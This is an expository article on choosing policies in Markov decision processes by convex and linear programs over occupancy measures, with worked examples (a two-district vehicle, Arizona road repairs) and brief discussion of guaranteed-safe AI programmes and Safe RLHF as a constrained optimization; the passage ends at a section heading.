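# Choosing policies in Markov decision processes by convex programs over occupancy measures

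## Markov decision processes and the occupancy measure

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly in response to a decision maker's actions. Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957. Planners use it when an action today changes the options available tomorrow. Arizona's highway department used an MDP to plan road repairs, and New York State's tax department used one to plan the collection of overdue taxes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, builds on the same model.

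A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and it scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores. Software can solve such problems reliably, because a solution that no small change improves is the best one overall. Searching for the best policy directly is a non-convex problem, because a mixture of two policies can score worse than the same mixture of their scores. The problem becomes convex when the unknown is instead the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that the system spends on each combination of state and action.

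Optimizing over the occupancy measure instead of the policy is most useful when several people with different aims depend on one policy. A limit that one of them demands becomes a linear inequality in the occupancy measure, and several formulas for weighing their interests against each other become concave functions of it, which a convex program can maximize.

### States, policies and returns

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting distribution μ(s) over the states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), and a reward function r(s,a). When the controller takes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s,a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

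One reward function is not enough when a decision affects several people or groups. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) gives each person or group, called a stakeholder, a separate reward function r_i. The stakeholders share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their reward functions.

A small example shows most of the mathematics. One vehicle serves two districts, A and B, and starts in A. At each step it either stays or moves to the other district, and both actions always succeed. Stakeholder 1 earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the vehicle stays in A, and stakeholder 2 earns 1 for each step on which it stays in B. Neither earns anything when the vehicle moves.

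Since the vehicle could run forever, its total reward could be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. For the two-district vehicle γ is 0.9. The return of stakeholder i under a policy is then

J_i = (1−γ) · E[ r_i(s₀,a₀) + γ r_i(s₁,a₁) + γ² r_i(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E denotes the expected value. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so J_i is a weighted average of the reward per step, with more weight on early steps. A stakeholder who earned 1 on every step would have a return of 1. Some texts leave out the factor (1−γ), among them a survey by Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. With γ = 0.9 the same stakeholder would then have a total of 10.

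If the vehicle stays in A forever, the returns (J1, J2) are (1, 0). If it drives to B immediately and stays there, the first step gives no reward and stakeholder 2 then receives 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9, so the returns are (0, 0.9).

### The occupancy measure and its flow constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy assigns to each state-action pair the number

x(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a),

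with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, offer a helpful reading in terms of a geometric distribution over time. Suppose the process ends after each step with probability 1−γ. Then x(s,a) is the probability that the controller was in state s taking action a on the final step.

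Returns are linear in x. The expected reward of stakeholder i at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s,a), of the probability of the pair times r_i(s,a). Multiplying by (1−γ)γᵗ, adding over t and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

J_i = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · r_i(s,a).

The rewards are fixed coefficients, and the policy affects the returns only through x. A single vector x therefore determines every stakeholder's return. For the vehicle, J1 is x(A,stay) and J2 is x(B,stay).

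Not every list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 can arise from a policy. A vehicle cannot spend time in B without first driving there. To find the exact conditions, add up x(s,a) over the actions, which gives the discounted share of time in state s, and separate the first step from the rest. The first step contributes (1−γ)μ(s). At any later step t, the system is in s because it was in some state s′ at step t−1, took some action a′ there and passed to s, which happens with probability P(s|s′,a′). Each of these later contributions carries one more factor of γ than the visit to s′ that led to it. Adding them up gives

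Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) · x(s′,a′), for every state s.

These equations, one for each state, are the flow constraints. The left side is the occupancy of state s, and the right side adds the contributions from starting in s and from transitions into s. Together with the condition x(s,a) ≥ 0, the equations define a convex region with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. Adding the equations over all states implies that the shares add up to 1, so this needs no separate constraint.

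The vehicle has four variables and two equations:

x(A,stay) + x(A,move) = 0.1 + 0.9 · [x(A,stay) + x(B,move)]

x(B,stay) + x(B,move) = 0.9 · [x(B,stay) + x(A,move)]

The starting mass of 0.1 appears only in the first, because the vehicle always starts in A.

### From the occupancy measure back to a policy

The equations would be of little use if some of their solutions matched no policy. In fact each solution matches one, and simple division recovers it:

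π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_a x(s,a).

The policy π gives each action in a state a probability equal to that action's share of the time spent in the state, so x(s,a) = π(a|s)ρ(s), where ρ(s) = Σ_a x(s,a). Substituting this into the flow constraints gives a square system of linear equations for ρ. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The true state occupancies of π also satisfy it, so they must equal ρ, and x is therefore the occupancy measure of π. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, set out this correspondence in detail.

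The formula is undefined for a state with zero occupancy, because it would divide zero by zero. The policy never reaches such a state, so any choice of action there leaves the returns unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues give all actions equal probability in these states.

The derivation of the flow constraints did not assume that the controller looks only at the present state, so the occupancy measure x of a policy that remembers its whole history also satisfies them. The division formula converts x into a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. Therefore, if the controller can see the state, memoryless policies can give stakeholders any expected returns that policies with memory can.

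Some applications use the long-run average reward instead of the discounted reward. The starting term then disappears from the flow constraints, and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 must be stated explicitly. For this case, Müller and Montúfar, as well as Belomestny and colleagues, assume that every policy settles into a single long-run pattern. The two-district vehicle violates this assumption, because under the policy "always stay", resting in A forever and resting in B forever are both stable patterns. The values x(A,stay) = x(B,stay) = 0.5 satisfy the undiscounted equations, and division turns them into "always stay", but a vehicle that starts in A and follows this policy never visits B. With a discount factor below 1, the shares in a solution always match those its policy produces.

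### Why averaging policies is different from averaging occupancy measures

We call the earlier policy of staying in A forever "remain", and the policy of driving to B at once and staying there "relocate". With the pairs in the order (A,stay), (A,move), (B,stay), (B,move), their occupancy measures are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0). The average of the two is (0.5, 0.05, 0.45, 0), and its returns are (0.5, 0.45), halfway between the returns of the original policies.

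If we average the policies themselves, the vehicle stays in A or leaves with probability one half each at every step it is there. After a few steps it has almost certainly left A for good, and its returns are about (0.09, 0.82). The policy that produces the halfway returns, given by the division formula, stays in A with probability 0.5/0.55 = 10/11 and leaves with probability 1/11. It has the same occupancy measure as tossing a fair coin once at the start to choose one of the two plans and then following that plan throughout.

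More generally, if the vehicle stays in A with probability θ at each step and never returns from B, then J1 = 0.1θ/(1 − 0.9θ). The return is 0.09 at θ = 0.5, 0.47 at θ = 0.9 and 1 at θ = 1. It rises slowly at first and then steeply, so the return at θ = 0.5 is far below 0.5, the average of the returns at θ = 0 and θ = 1, which is a simple example of the policy problem's non-convexity.

Because the two policies here differ in only one state, the occupancy measures of their mixtures move along the straight line between the two policies' occupancy measures, though at an uneven speed as the mixing weight changes. Müller and Montúfar prove that the path is straight whenever two policies differ in a single state. When two policies differ in k states, the occupancy measure of their mixture is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to k in the mixing weight, and the path can bend away from the line.

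The vehicle example also shows the bend. The policy "stay in both districts" has returns (1, 0), and "move in both districts", under which the vehicle shuttles endlessly, has returns (0, 0). Both policies give stakeholder 2 nothing, as does any average of their occupancy measures. Yet the policy that chooses staying or moving at random in both districts has returns (0.275, 0.225). Stakeholder 2 benefits because the vehicle sometimes drives to B and then stays there, which it never does under either of the original policies.

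### Corners and deterministic policies

A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each state. The corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Müller and Montúfar trace this result to work by Cyrus Derman in 1970 and by Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz in 1991.

Suppose a policy randomizes between two actions in some state that it visits. Replacing the random choice with one action or the other gives two new policies that differ only in that state, so the original occupancy measure lies strictly between theirs on a straight line and is not a corner of the polytope. Conversely, suppose the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy were an average of two others. Occupancies cannot be negative, so both of the others must be zero wherever it is zero. All three policies then take the same action in every state they visit, so their occupancy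 measures are equal, and the deterministic policy's measure is a corner.

The vehicle has two actions in each of two states, so it has four deterministic policies. They give only three corners, because the action in B does not matter if the vehicle never leaves A.

| Action in A | Action in B | x(A,stay) | x(A,move) | x(B,stay) | x(B,move) | Returns (J1, J2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
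| move | stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | (0, 0.9) |
| move | move | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 | (0, 0) |

So the occupancy polytope of the vehicle is a triangle.

The number of corners grows very quickly with the size of the model. A model with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion, but an occupancy measure for it has only 80 entries and satisfies 20 equations. An algorithm that works with these equations doesn't have to list the corners.

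### The linear program and its dual

With a single reward function r, the best policy comes from the following program:

maximize Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · r(s,a)

subject to the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. Müller and Montúfar credit it to Alan Manne and Guy De Ghellinck, who published separately in 1960, and to François d'Epenoux in 1963. Belomestny and colleagues note that when the probabilities, rewards and discount factor are rational numbers, standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. A linear program that has an optimum has one at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal whenever there is one reward function and no further constraint.

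Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which approaches the same optimal value from the other side. Here the dual has one unknown V(s) for each state:

minimize (1−γ) · Σ_s μ(s) · V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) · V(s′), for every s and a.

V(s) is an upper estimate of the total discounted reward that a controller can collect from state s onwards, without the factor (1−γ). The constraint requires the estimate to be at least the immediate reward of any action plus the discounted estimate for wherever that action leads. To see why this bounds every policy, multiply each constraint by x(s,a) and add them all up. The left-hand terms and the terms in γ combine into the flow constraints, and what remains is

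Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · r(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) · Σ_s μ(s) · V(s).

Any V that satisfies the constraints therefore gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. At the optimum, the smallest such bound equals the highest return. An optimal policy then uses an action in a state only if the constraint for that state and action holds with equality, meaning that no other action is better there.

Few people need the linear program for a single reward function, because they can use value iteration instead. Value iteration starts with rough estimates V(s) and repeatedly replaces each with the right-hand side of its constraint for the best action. Each round shrinks the error by a factor of γ. Müller and Montúfar also point out that the non-convexity of the policy problem is fairly harmless here, because under mild conditions a policy that no small change improves is optimal.

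The linear program is useful when the problem involves more than maximizing a single reward. Milosevic and Scherf observe that dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, no longer applies once the objective is nonlinear or the problem has constraints. The convex program over x still applies, provided that the objective is concave and the constraints are convex. They also warn that when a neural network represents the policy, the occupancy measure depends on the network's parameters in a highly non-convex way, so a training method that adjusts those parameters step by step loses the guarantee that convexity provides. Convexity helps most directly when the model is small enough to write x out in full. It also requires that the controller can see the state. If some states look the same to the controller, the policy must treat them alike, which adds polynomial constraints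 that generally destroy convexity.

### What the vehicle can offer its two stakeholders

With two stakeholders there is no longer a single best return. A pair of returns is Pareto optimal if no policy can raise one of them without lowering the other, and the set of such pairs is the Pareto frontier. For the vehicle the frontier follows from the two flow constraints. Solving them for the two staying variables gives

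J1 = x(A,stay) = 1 − 10 x(A,move) + 9 x(B,move)

J2 = x(B,stay) = 9 x(A,move) − 10 x(B,move).

Eliminating x(A,move) leaves

J2 = 0.9 (1 − J1) − 1.9 x(B,move).

Driving back from B to A can only hurt. For a given J1, each unit of discounted time that the vehicle spends on that trip costs stakeholder 2 a further 1.9. Setting x(B,move) to zero gives the frontier,

J2 = 0.9 (1 − J1), with J1 between 0 and 1.

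It is a straight line from (1, 0), the policy "remain", to (0, 0.9), the policy "relocate". The points between them belong to policies that leave A at random and then stay in B. The second endpoint has 0.9 instead of 1 because reaching B takes one step, and the discount gives slightly less weight to everything after that step.

The most obvious way to choose a point on the frontier is to maximize the sum of the returns. On the frontier, J1 + J2 = 0.9 + 0.1 J1, which is largest at J1 = 1. The sum is then 1, the returns are (1, 0), and stakeholder 2 gets nothing. The dual confirms that no policy can do better, since V(A) = V(B) = 10 meets all four constraints for the summed rewards and gives an upper bound of 0.1 × 10 = 1. This is because every step earns one of the stakeholders a reward of 1 unless the vehicle is moving. The sum is therefore the share of time the vehicle is not on the road,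 which is largest when it never moves.

Changing the weights in the sum does not help much, because linear programs generally have optima at corners. If J2 is weighted more than 1/0.9 (about 1.11) times as heavily as J1, the optimum moves to (0, 0.9) and stakeholder 1 gets nothing. Below that ratio it stays at (1, 0). At exactly that ratio all points on the frontier tie, so the objective does not favour a compromise. To share the vehicle, one has to add a limit, such as a minimum return for stakeholder 2, or replace the sum with a welfare function that rewards balance, such as the smaller of the two returns (max-min welfare) or their product (Nash welfare). These changes leave the flow constraints the same and the problem convex.

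### Provable policies for several stakeholders

Because these programs are exact, their solutions can be checked without trusting the software that found them or knowing how it works. Given the numbers x(s,a), anyone can verify by simple arithmetic that they satisfy the flow constraints and that each stakeholder's return meets an agreed minimum. With the dual values, they can also verify that the solution is optimal.

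Researchers have proposed making artificial intelligence safe through guarantees of this kind on a much larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components together. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves. A safety specification defines which behaviour is acceptable. A verifier provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, for example by a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

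An MDP with limits on returns is a small example of this pattern. The transition probabilities are the world model, the inequalities J_i ≥ d_i (where d_i is the minimum promised to stakeholder i) are the specification, and the arithmetic check is the verifier. The main weakness is that if the transition probabilities are wrong, a policy can pass the check and still give stakeholder i less than d_i. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model need not describe the whole world, but they want it to cover all the future effects that matter for the specification and to be conservative where feasible. That is hard to achieve outside small, well-measured systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design as a research area and describes sound world models as still challenging to construct.

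The largest public effort in this direction is Safeguarded AI, a programme run since mid-2024 by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is a government body that funds high-risk research, and its *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59m. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers".

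The programme has since dropped a planned machine-learning phase. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop to arrive soon without its help. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of its thesis. She reported that £18m had moved from the machine-learning work to software tools for formal modelling and proof, and wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 proposal and the programme's founding director, is now its technical advisor.

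As of early December 2026, the applied work concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight new projects with £22m to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. It abandoned a planned second call for applications to physical systems, although existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to their scheduled end. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page showed both active and closed theory projects, with rolling funding open for cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

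One part of the programme deals with how to decide what a specification should require when the people it affects want different things, as in the two-district vehicle example. A proof that a system meets its specification does not settle that. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced six teams to connect specifications and verification with the values of society. Ammann describes the aim as finding processes through which diverse groups can deliberate over acceptable risks, together with "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining their preferences, including when information about those preferences is incomplete. The thesis treats this as an open challenge. It also calls for a modelling language far broader than finite MDPs, covering continuous states and several kinds of uncertainty. For finite MDPs, the bargaining part already has exact answers, because a bargaining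 rule with a concave objective changes only the function that the program maximizes over x.

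## Arizona road repairs: linear constraints on a policy

In the early 1980s the Arizona Department of Transportation began planning its road repairs with a linear program that included limits on the condition of the network. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes the model, which covered 7,400 miles of highway. According to a later paper on the system, *20/30 Hindsight*, a Markov process represents how traffic and weather wear the pavement down and how far different levels of funding improve it. The linear program minimizes the cost of keeping the whole network at specified standards, which are its constraints.

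### A network of a thousand miles

A small invented example shows how such a program works. A network has 1,000 miles of road, each in good or poor condition. Every year the highway department does routine maintenance on the good miles and chooses between routine maintenance and resurfacing for each poor mile.

- Routine maintenance costs $1,000 a mile. A good mile has a 20% chance of being poor the next year, and a poor mile stays poor.
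- Resurfacing costs $11,000 a mile and turns a poor mile into a good one by the next year.

The department wants at least 60% of the network to be good in the long run, at the lowest yearly cost. The unknowns are three shares of the network: x(good,routine), x(poor,routine) and x(poor,resurface). In the long run, the department must resurface as many miles each year as wear out, so the flow constraint is

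x(poor,resurface) = 0.2 · x(good,routine).

The three shares add up to 1, and the standard is the inequality x(good,routine) ≥ 0.6. The yearly cost per mile, in thousands of dollars, is

x(good,routine) + x(poor,routine) + 11 x(poor,resurface) = 1 + 10 x(poor,resurface) = 1 + 2 x(good,routine).

Good roads are expensive to maintain, so the cheapest solution keeps exactly 60% of the network in good condition. The department resurfaces 12% of the network each year and leaves another 28% in poor condition, at a total cost of $2.2m.

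The division formula turns these shares into a policy that resurfaces a poor mile with probability 0.12/0.40, or 30%. An occupancy here is a share of road miles, and the department can treat miles in the same condition differently, so it can carry out this policy by resurfacing 120 of the 400 poor miles this year. The two deterministic policies are much less attractive. If the department resurfaces every poor mile, 83% of the network is good but the bill rises to $2.67m. If it resurfaces none, the whole network eventually becomes poor.

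The program above describes a network that has settled into its long-run pattern. A network that starts with 400 good miles and 600 poor ones needs a second program to cover the transition, with a separate set of shares x_t(s,a) for each year t. The flow constraints link each year to the next, and a budget adds one linear constraint per year. Suppose the department can spend at most $3m a year, which pays for 200 miles of resurfacing, and wants 600 good miles within two years. The cheapest plan resurfaces 180 miles in the first year, which brings the number of good miles to 500, and 200 in the second, which brings it to 600. The plan leaves as much work as the budget allows to the second year because a new surface starts to wear out immediately.

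### What Arizona saved, and why it changed systems

*A Statewide Pavement Management System* puts the saving in the first year, 1980–81, at $14m, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads. It forecasts a further $101m over the next four years. These are the designers' own figures. Two of the paper's three authors had helped the consultancy Woodward-Clyde develop the system, according to the title page of Kulkarni, Golabi and colleagues (1980), *Development of a Network Optimization System*. The third worked for the department. The saving also depends on an estimate of what Arizona would otherwise have spent.

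Later evaluations suggest that this sort of planning pays for itself, though they do not isolate the effect of the linear program. *Quantifying the Benefits of Good Pavement Asset Management* (Hudson and Haas, 2015) draws on 20 years of evaluations at several agencies and reports benefits of $5m to $20m for each $1m spent on pavement management.

A program over shares of road determines how many miles a department should resurface, but not which ones. Finer categories help a little. Li, Xie and Haas, in *Reliability-Based Processing of Markov Chains for Modeling Pavement Network Deterioration*, mention a later Arizona model with 15 categories of highway, defined partly by traffic volume. By 2006 the department had replaced its probabilistic system. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*,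 explain that the old tools had been adequate for their original purpose, but the department now also wanted to plan maintenance operations and individual rehabilitation projects. They worked for Stantec, which supplied the new software.

### The constrained MDP

The general problem has one reward function r₀ to maximize and K further reward functions r₁, …, r_K, each with a minimum d_k:

maximize Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · r₀(s,a)

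subject to the flow constraints, x(s,a) ≥ 0, and

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · r_k(s,a) ≥ d_k, for k = 1, …, K.

This is a constrained MDP. An upper limit on a cost fits the same form if we negate the cost. Cyrus Derman and Lodewijk Kallenberg developed much of the theory for finite models, and Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard reference. Each limit keeps only the part of the occupancy polytope on one side of a hyperplane. That part is still a polytope, so the problem is still a linear program.

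The limits can be nonlinear as long as they are convex. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives several examples. One keeps the occupancy measure close to that of an expert the controller should imitate. Another limits how much worse the policy could perform if the true cost function were a different one from a known set.

For the two-district vehicle, suppose stakeholder 2 insists on a return of at least 0.3, and the program maximizes J1 subject to that limit. The Pareto frontier is J2 = 0.9(1 − J1), so the best possible J1 is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 2/3. The full solution is

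x(A,stay) = 2/3, x(A,move) = 1/30, x(B,stay) = 0.3, x(B,move) = 0.

By the division formula, the vehicle leaves A with probability (1/30)/(7/10) = 1/21 at each step and then stays in B. Maximizing J1 + J2 under the same limit gives the same answer.

Deterministic policies do badly under the constraint J2 ≥ 0.3. Of the three corners of the vehicle's polytope, only "relocate" satisfies it, giving stakeholder 2 a return of 0.9, three times the minimum, and stakeholder 1 nothing. The optimum is at a new corner, which the constraint creates partway along the edge between "remain" and "relocate". Stakeholder 1's return falls by about 1.11 units for each extra unit guaranteed to stakeholder 2, and the constraint's multiplier gives this rate.

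Limits can also conflict. If stakeholder 1 demands 0.6 and stakeholder 2 demands 0.5, no policy can satisfy both. Every policy satisfies 0.9 J1 + J2 ≤ 0.9, but meeting both demands would require 0.9 J1 + J2 to be at least 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04. In such cases, the algorithm of Grontas and colleagues detects that the limits cannot all be met and computes a policy that violates them as little as possible.

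### Why K limits need at most K+1 deterministic policies

The solution for the vehicle mixes two deterministic policies, "remain" with weight 2/3 and "relocate" with weight 1/3. In general, a problem with K limits has an optimal solution that mixes at most K+1 deterministic policies.

Each corner of the occupancy polytope is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, so every occupancy measure is a weighted average of these corners. We can therefore rewrite the program with the weights as unknowns, one for each deterministic policy. The rewritten program is far too large to solve for most models, but apart from non-negativity, its only constraints are the K limits and the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Some optimal solution is at a corner of the new feasible set, where the number of non-zero weights is at most the number of these K+1 constraints. So at most K+1 policies have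 a positive weight in that solution.

The same count in the original variables limits how much a single policy needs to randomize. A model with S states has S flow constraints and K limits, so at most S + K of the numbers x(s,a) are non-zero at a corner. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one non-zero x(s,a), which leaves at most K extra actions across the whole model. With one limit, the policy randomizes in at most one state. The road department randomizes only for poor miles, and the vehicle only in A.

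Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove that the rule also holds for undiscounted models that can have infinitely many states and actions. In these models the process can stop in a final state with zero cost, but some policies may never reach it and so have infinite occupancy measures. The proof assumes that costs are non-negative, that policies with infinite occupancy measures are not optimal, and that some mild conditions hold. The result for discounted models is older, and it fits the same framework if we treat discounting as a chance of stopping after each step.

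### Which limits are linear

Any limit on an expected total or average, such as a stakeholder's return, fuel use or money spent, is linear in x. A limit on how often something happens is a special case, with a reward of 1 where it happens and 0 elsewhere. For example, "at most 5% of discounted time in district B" is x(B,stay) + x(B,move) ≤ 0.05.

Some ratios are linear as well after rearrangement. The rule "resurface at least a quarter of the poor miles" becomes

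x(poor,resurface) ≥ 0.25 · [x(poor,routine) + x(poor,resurface)],

and a requirement that one stakeholder should get at least half as much as another becomes J2 − 0.5 J1 ≥ 0.

The probability of ever reaching a state is harder to constrain, because an occupancy measure gives only the average time spent there. A 10% share of time could come from long stays in a few runs or short visits in all of them. To distinguish these cases, we can add a flag to the state description that switches from 0 to 1 at the first visit and never switches back. Each run then has at most one switch, so the expected number of switches equals the probability of reaching the state. This expected number is a sum of occupancies multiplied by transition probabilities, so it is linear in the occupancies. The occupancies must be undiscounted, since discounting would give later arrivals less weight.

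Xuan and Wang's *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses an extension of this kind for tasks such as "visit region A, then region B". The extended model tracks progress on two tasks at once, one to complete as often as possible and the other with at least a given probability. A linear program on this model then finds the best policy.

In their smallest example, the best policy needs both memory and randomization. The controller starts in one of two states with equal probability. It must maximize the probability of reaching a goal while visiting a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. From the first state it can do both if it remembers whether it has visited the checkpoint. From the second it can reach only one of them, and the best policy picks the checkpoint 80% of the time and the goal 20% of the time. It therefore visits the checkpoint with probability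 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6. Without randomization, the controller would always have to choose the checkpoint from the second state, and the probability of reaching the goal would fall to 0.5.

A minimum that must hold in every run is not a function of x, and neither is a limit on tail risk, such as "the return may fall below 0.3 in at most 10% of runs". Two policies can have the same occupancy measure and still differ in whether they meet these limits.

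### Averages and single runs

A serious objection is that stakeholder 2's guarantee of 0.3 holds only on average. Stakeholder 2 may care about only one run, and the guarantee might be worth nothing in that run. The following three policies for the vehicle have the same occupancy measure, and so the same returns of (2/3, 0.3). The return in a single run is the discounted reward that stakeholder 2 receives in that run.

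| Policy | Runs in which stakeholder 2 gets less than 0.3 | Worst case for stakeholder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose once at the start: "relocate" with probability 1/3, otherwise "remain" | 67% | 0 |
| Leave A with probability 1/21 at each step, then stay in B | 58% | arbitrarily close to 0 |
| Stay in A for 10 steps (probability 0.56) or 11 steps (probability 0.44), then move to B for good | 44% | 0.28 |

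The objection is correct about the first two policies, because under both, stakeholder 2 falls short of the promised minimum in most runs. The linear program cannot distinguish among the three policies, and the division formula always returns the second.

A clock, which only the third policy uses, offers a remedy. If the vehicle always stays in A for exactly 10 steps and then moves to B for good, stakeholder 2 gets 0.9¹¹, or 0.31, in every run. Stakeholder 1 gets 0.65 instead of 0.67, so in this case a deterministic policy gives stakeholder 2 a firm guarantee with only a small loss to stakeholder 1.

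The vehicle is an easy case because its transitions are certain. In general, a limit on tail risk becomes linear again only if the state also records the reward or cost accumulated so far. Grontas and colleagues point out that these totals are continuous variables, which makes methods based on a table of states effectively intractable. A planner can round the totals to a grid, but the number of states grows quickly, especially with several stakeholders.

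Another approach, which needs no extra states, is to tighten the limit on the average until it also rules out most bad runs. Stakeholder 2 can never get more than 0.9 in a run. If the average is at least 0.84, the average shortfall from 0.9 is at most 0.06, so by Markov's inequality a shortfall of 0.6 or more can occur in at most 10% of runs. This holds for any policy, but the tighter limit is much stricter than necessary. It would leave stakeholder 1 with at most 0.07, while the policy with the clock gives them 0.65 and never lets stakeholder 2 fall below 0.3.

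A limit of zero on the expected time in a forbidden state needs no such correction. Time cannot be negative, so if the expected time is zero, the probability of ever entering the state is also zero. An absolute prohibition can therefore be written as a linear constraint, and it holds in every run as long as the model is right and some policy can satisfy it.

The objection matters less for Arizona, because much of the random variation averages out over a highway network of thousands of miles. If miles wore out independently, the share of good road in the invented network would stay within about three percentage points of 60% in most years. But a harsh winter damages many miles at once, so the real variation would be larger. A standard for the whole network also doesn't protect any particular town. If the department randomly picks which 30% of poor miles to resurface each year, a poor mile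 waits a little over three years on average. If it always picks the most convenient ones, the shares are the same, but some roads may never be resurfaced. A separate minimum for each region would prevent a whole region from being neglected, and this constraint is linear if the model's state includes the region.

Some planners deliberately accept some risk in individual runs. Xuan and Wang give the example of surveillance drones that must return to base for inspection and charging. Requiring every drone to return could make the surveillance much less effective, so an operator may prefer to limit the probability of losing one. This is reasonable when the operator bears the loss and flies many missions. It is harder to justify when the loss falls on a stakeholder who has only one run, and who would have more reason to ask for the clock. The difference between average and actual outcomes also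 affects welfare functions, as the shared buses example will show.

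## Language models under a safety limit: multipliers as welfare weights

Developers want language models to be helpful without giving answers that could hurt someone. These aims often conflict, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's judgements of which response is better, then adjusts the language model to score highly on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored safety separately and maximized expected helpfulness subject to a cap on expected harm. This is a constrained program like the one for Arizona's roads.

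Writing text is an MDP with deterministic transitions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. The language model is the policy. Only one path leads to each state, so the occupancy of a finished response is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model gives that response to it. Expected helpfulness and expected safety are linear in these occupancies.

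There are far too many possible responses to write out the linear program, so developers use a multiplier for each limit instead.

### How a limit becomes a weight

Let J_0 be the return to maximize, and let d_i be the minimum for each other return J_i. The Lagrangian replaces the limits with penalties:

L(x,λ) = J_0(x) + Σ_i λ_i · (J_i(x) − d_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

Here x can be any point of the occupancy polytope, including one that violates the limits. A policy that falls short of limit i loses λ_i for each unit of shortfall.

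Let D(λ) be the largest value of L over the polytope for given multipliers λ. If a policy meets every limit, the added terms are zero or positive, so L is at least J_0. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best J_0 that the limits allow. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this bound. Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best J_0. In a finite linear program, strong duality holds whenever some policy meets the limits.

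Now let x* be an optimal solution and λ* the optimal multipliers. Then

J_0(x*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(x*,λ*) = J_0(x*) + Σ_i λ_i* · (J_i(x*) − d_i) ≥ J_0(x*).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. It follows that x* maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. Since the terms λ_i*d_i are constants, x* also maximizes

J_0 + Σ_i λ_i* J_i

over all policies, with no limits at all. Each limit acts as a welfare weight on the stakeholder it protects.

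The chain also shows that λ_i*(J_i(x*) − d_i) is zero for every limit, a property called complementary slackness. If the policy gives a stakeholder more than the promised minimum, that limit's multiplier is zero, so the limit adds no weight.

Strong duality needs an extra assumption when the limits are curved or the model has infinitely many states. The usual one is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to exceed every minimum by a margin. This condition also bounds the multipliers. If a policy with objective value J̄ exceeds every minimum by at least ξ, the multipliers sum to at most (J_0(x*) − J̄)/ξ.

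In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed a similar result in economics, that a competitive market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of how much they value an extra dollar, so if an extra dollar matters less to the rich, the rich get more weight. These Negishi weights follow from what people own, much as multipliers follow from the limits, and nobody chooses them directly. Nash welfare, which a later case covers, gives each stakeholder the weight 1/J_i.

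### A price that leaves the policy open

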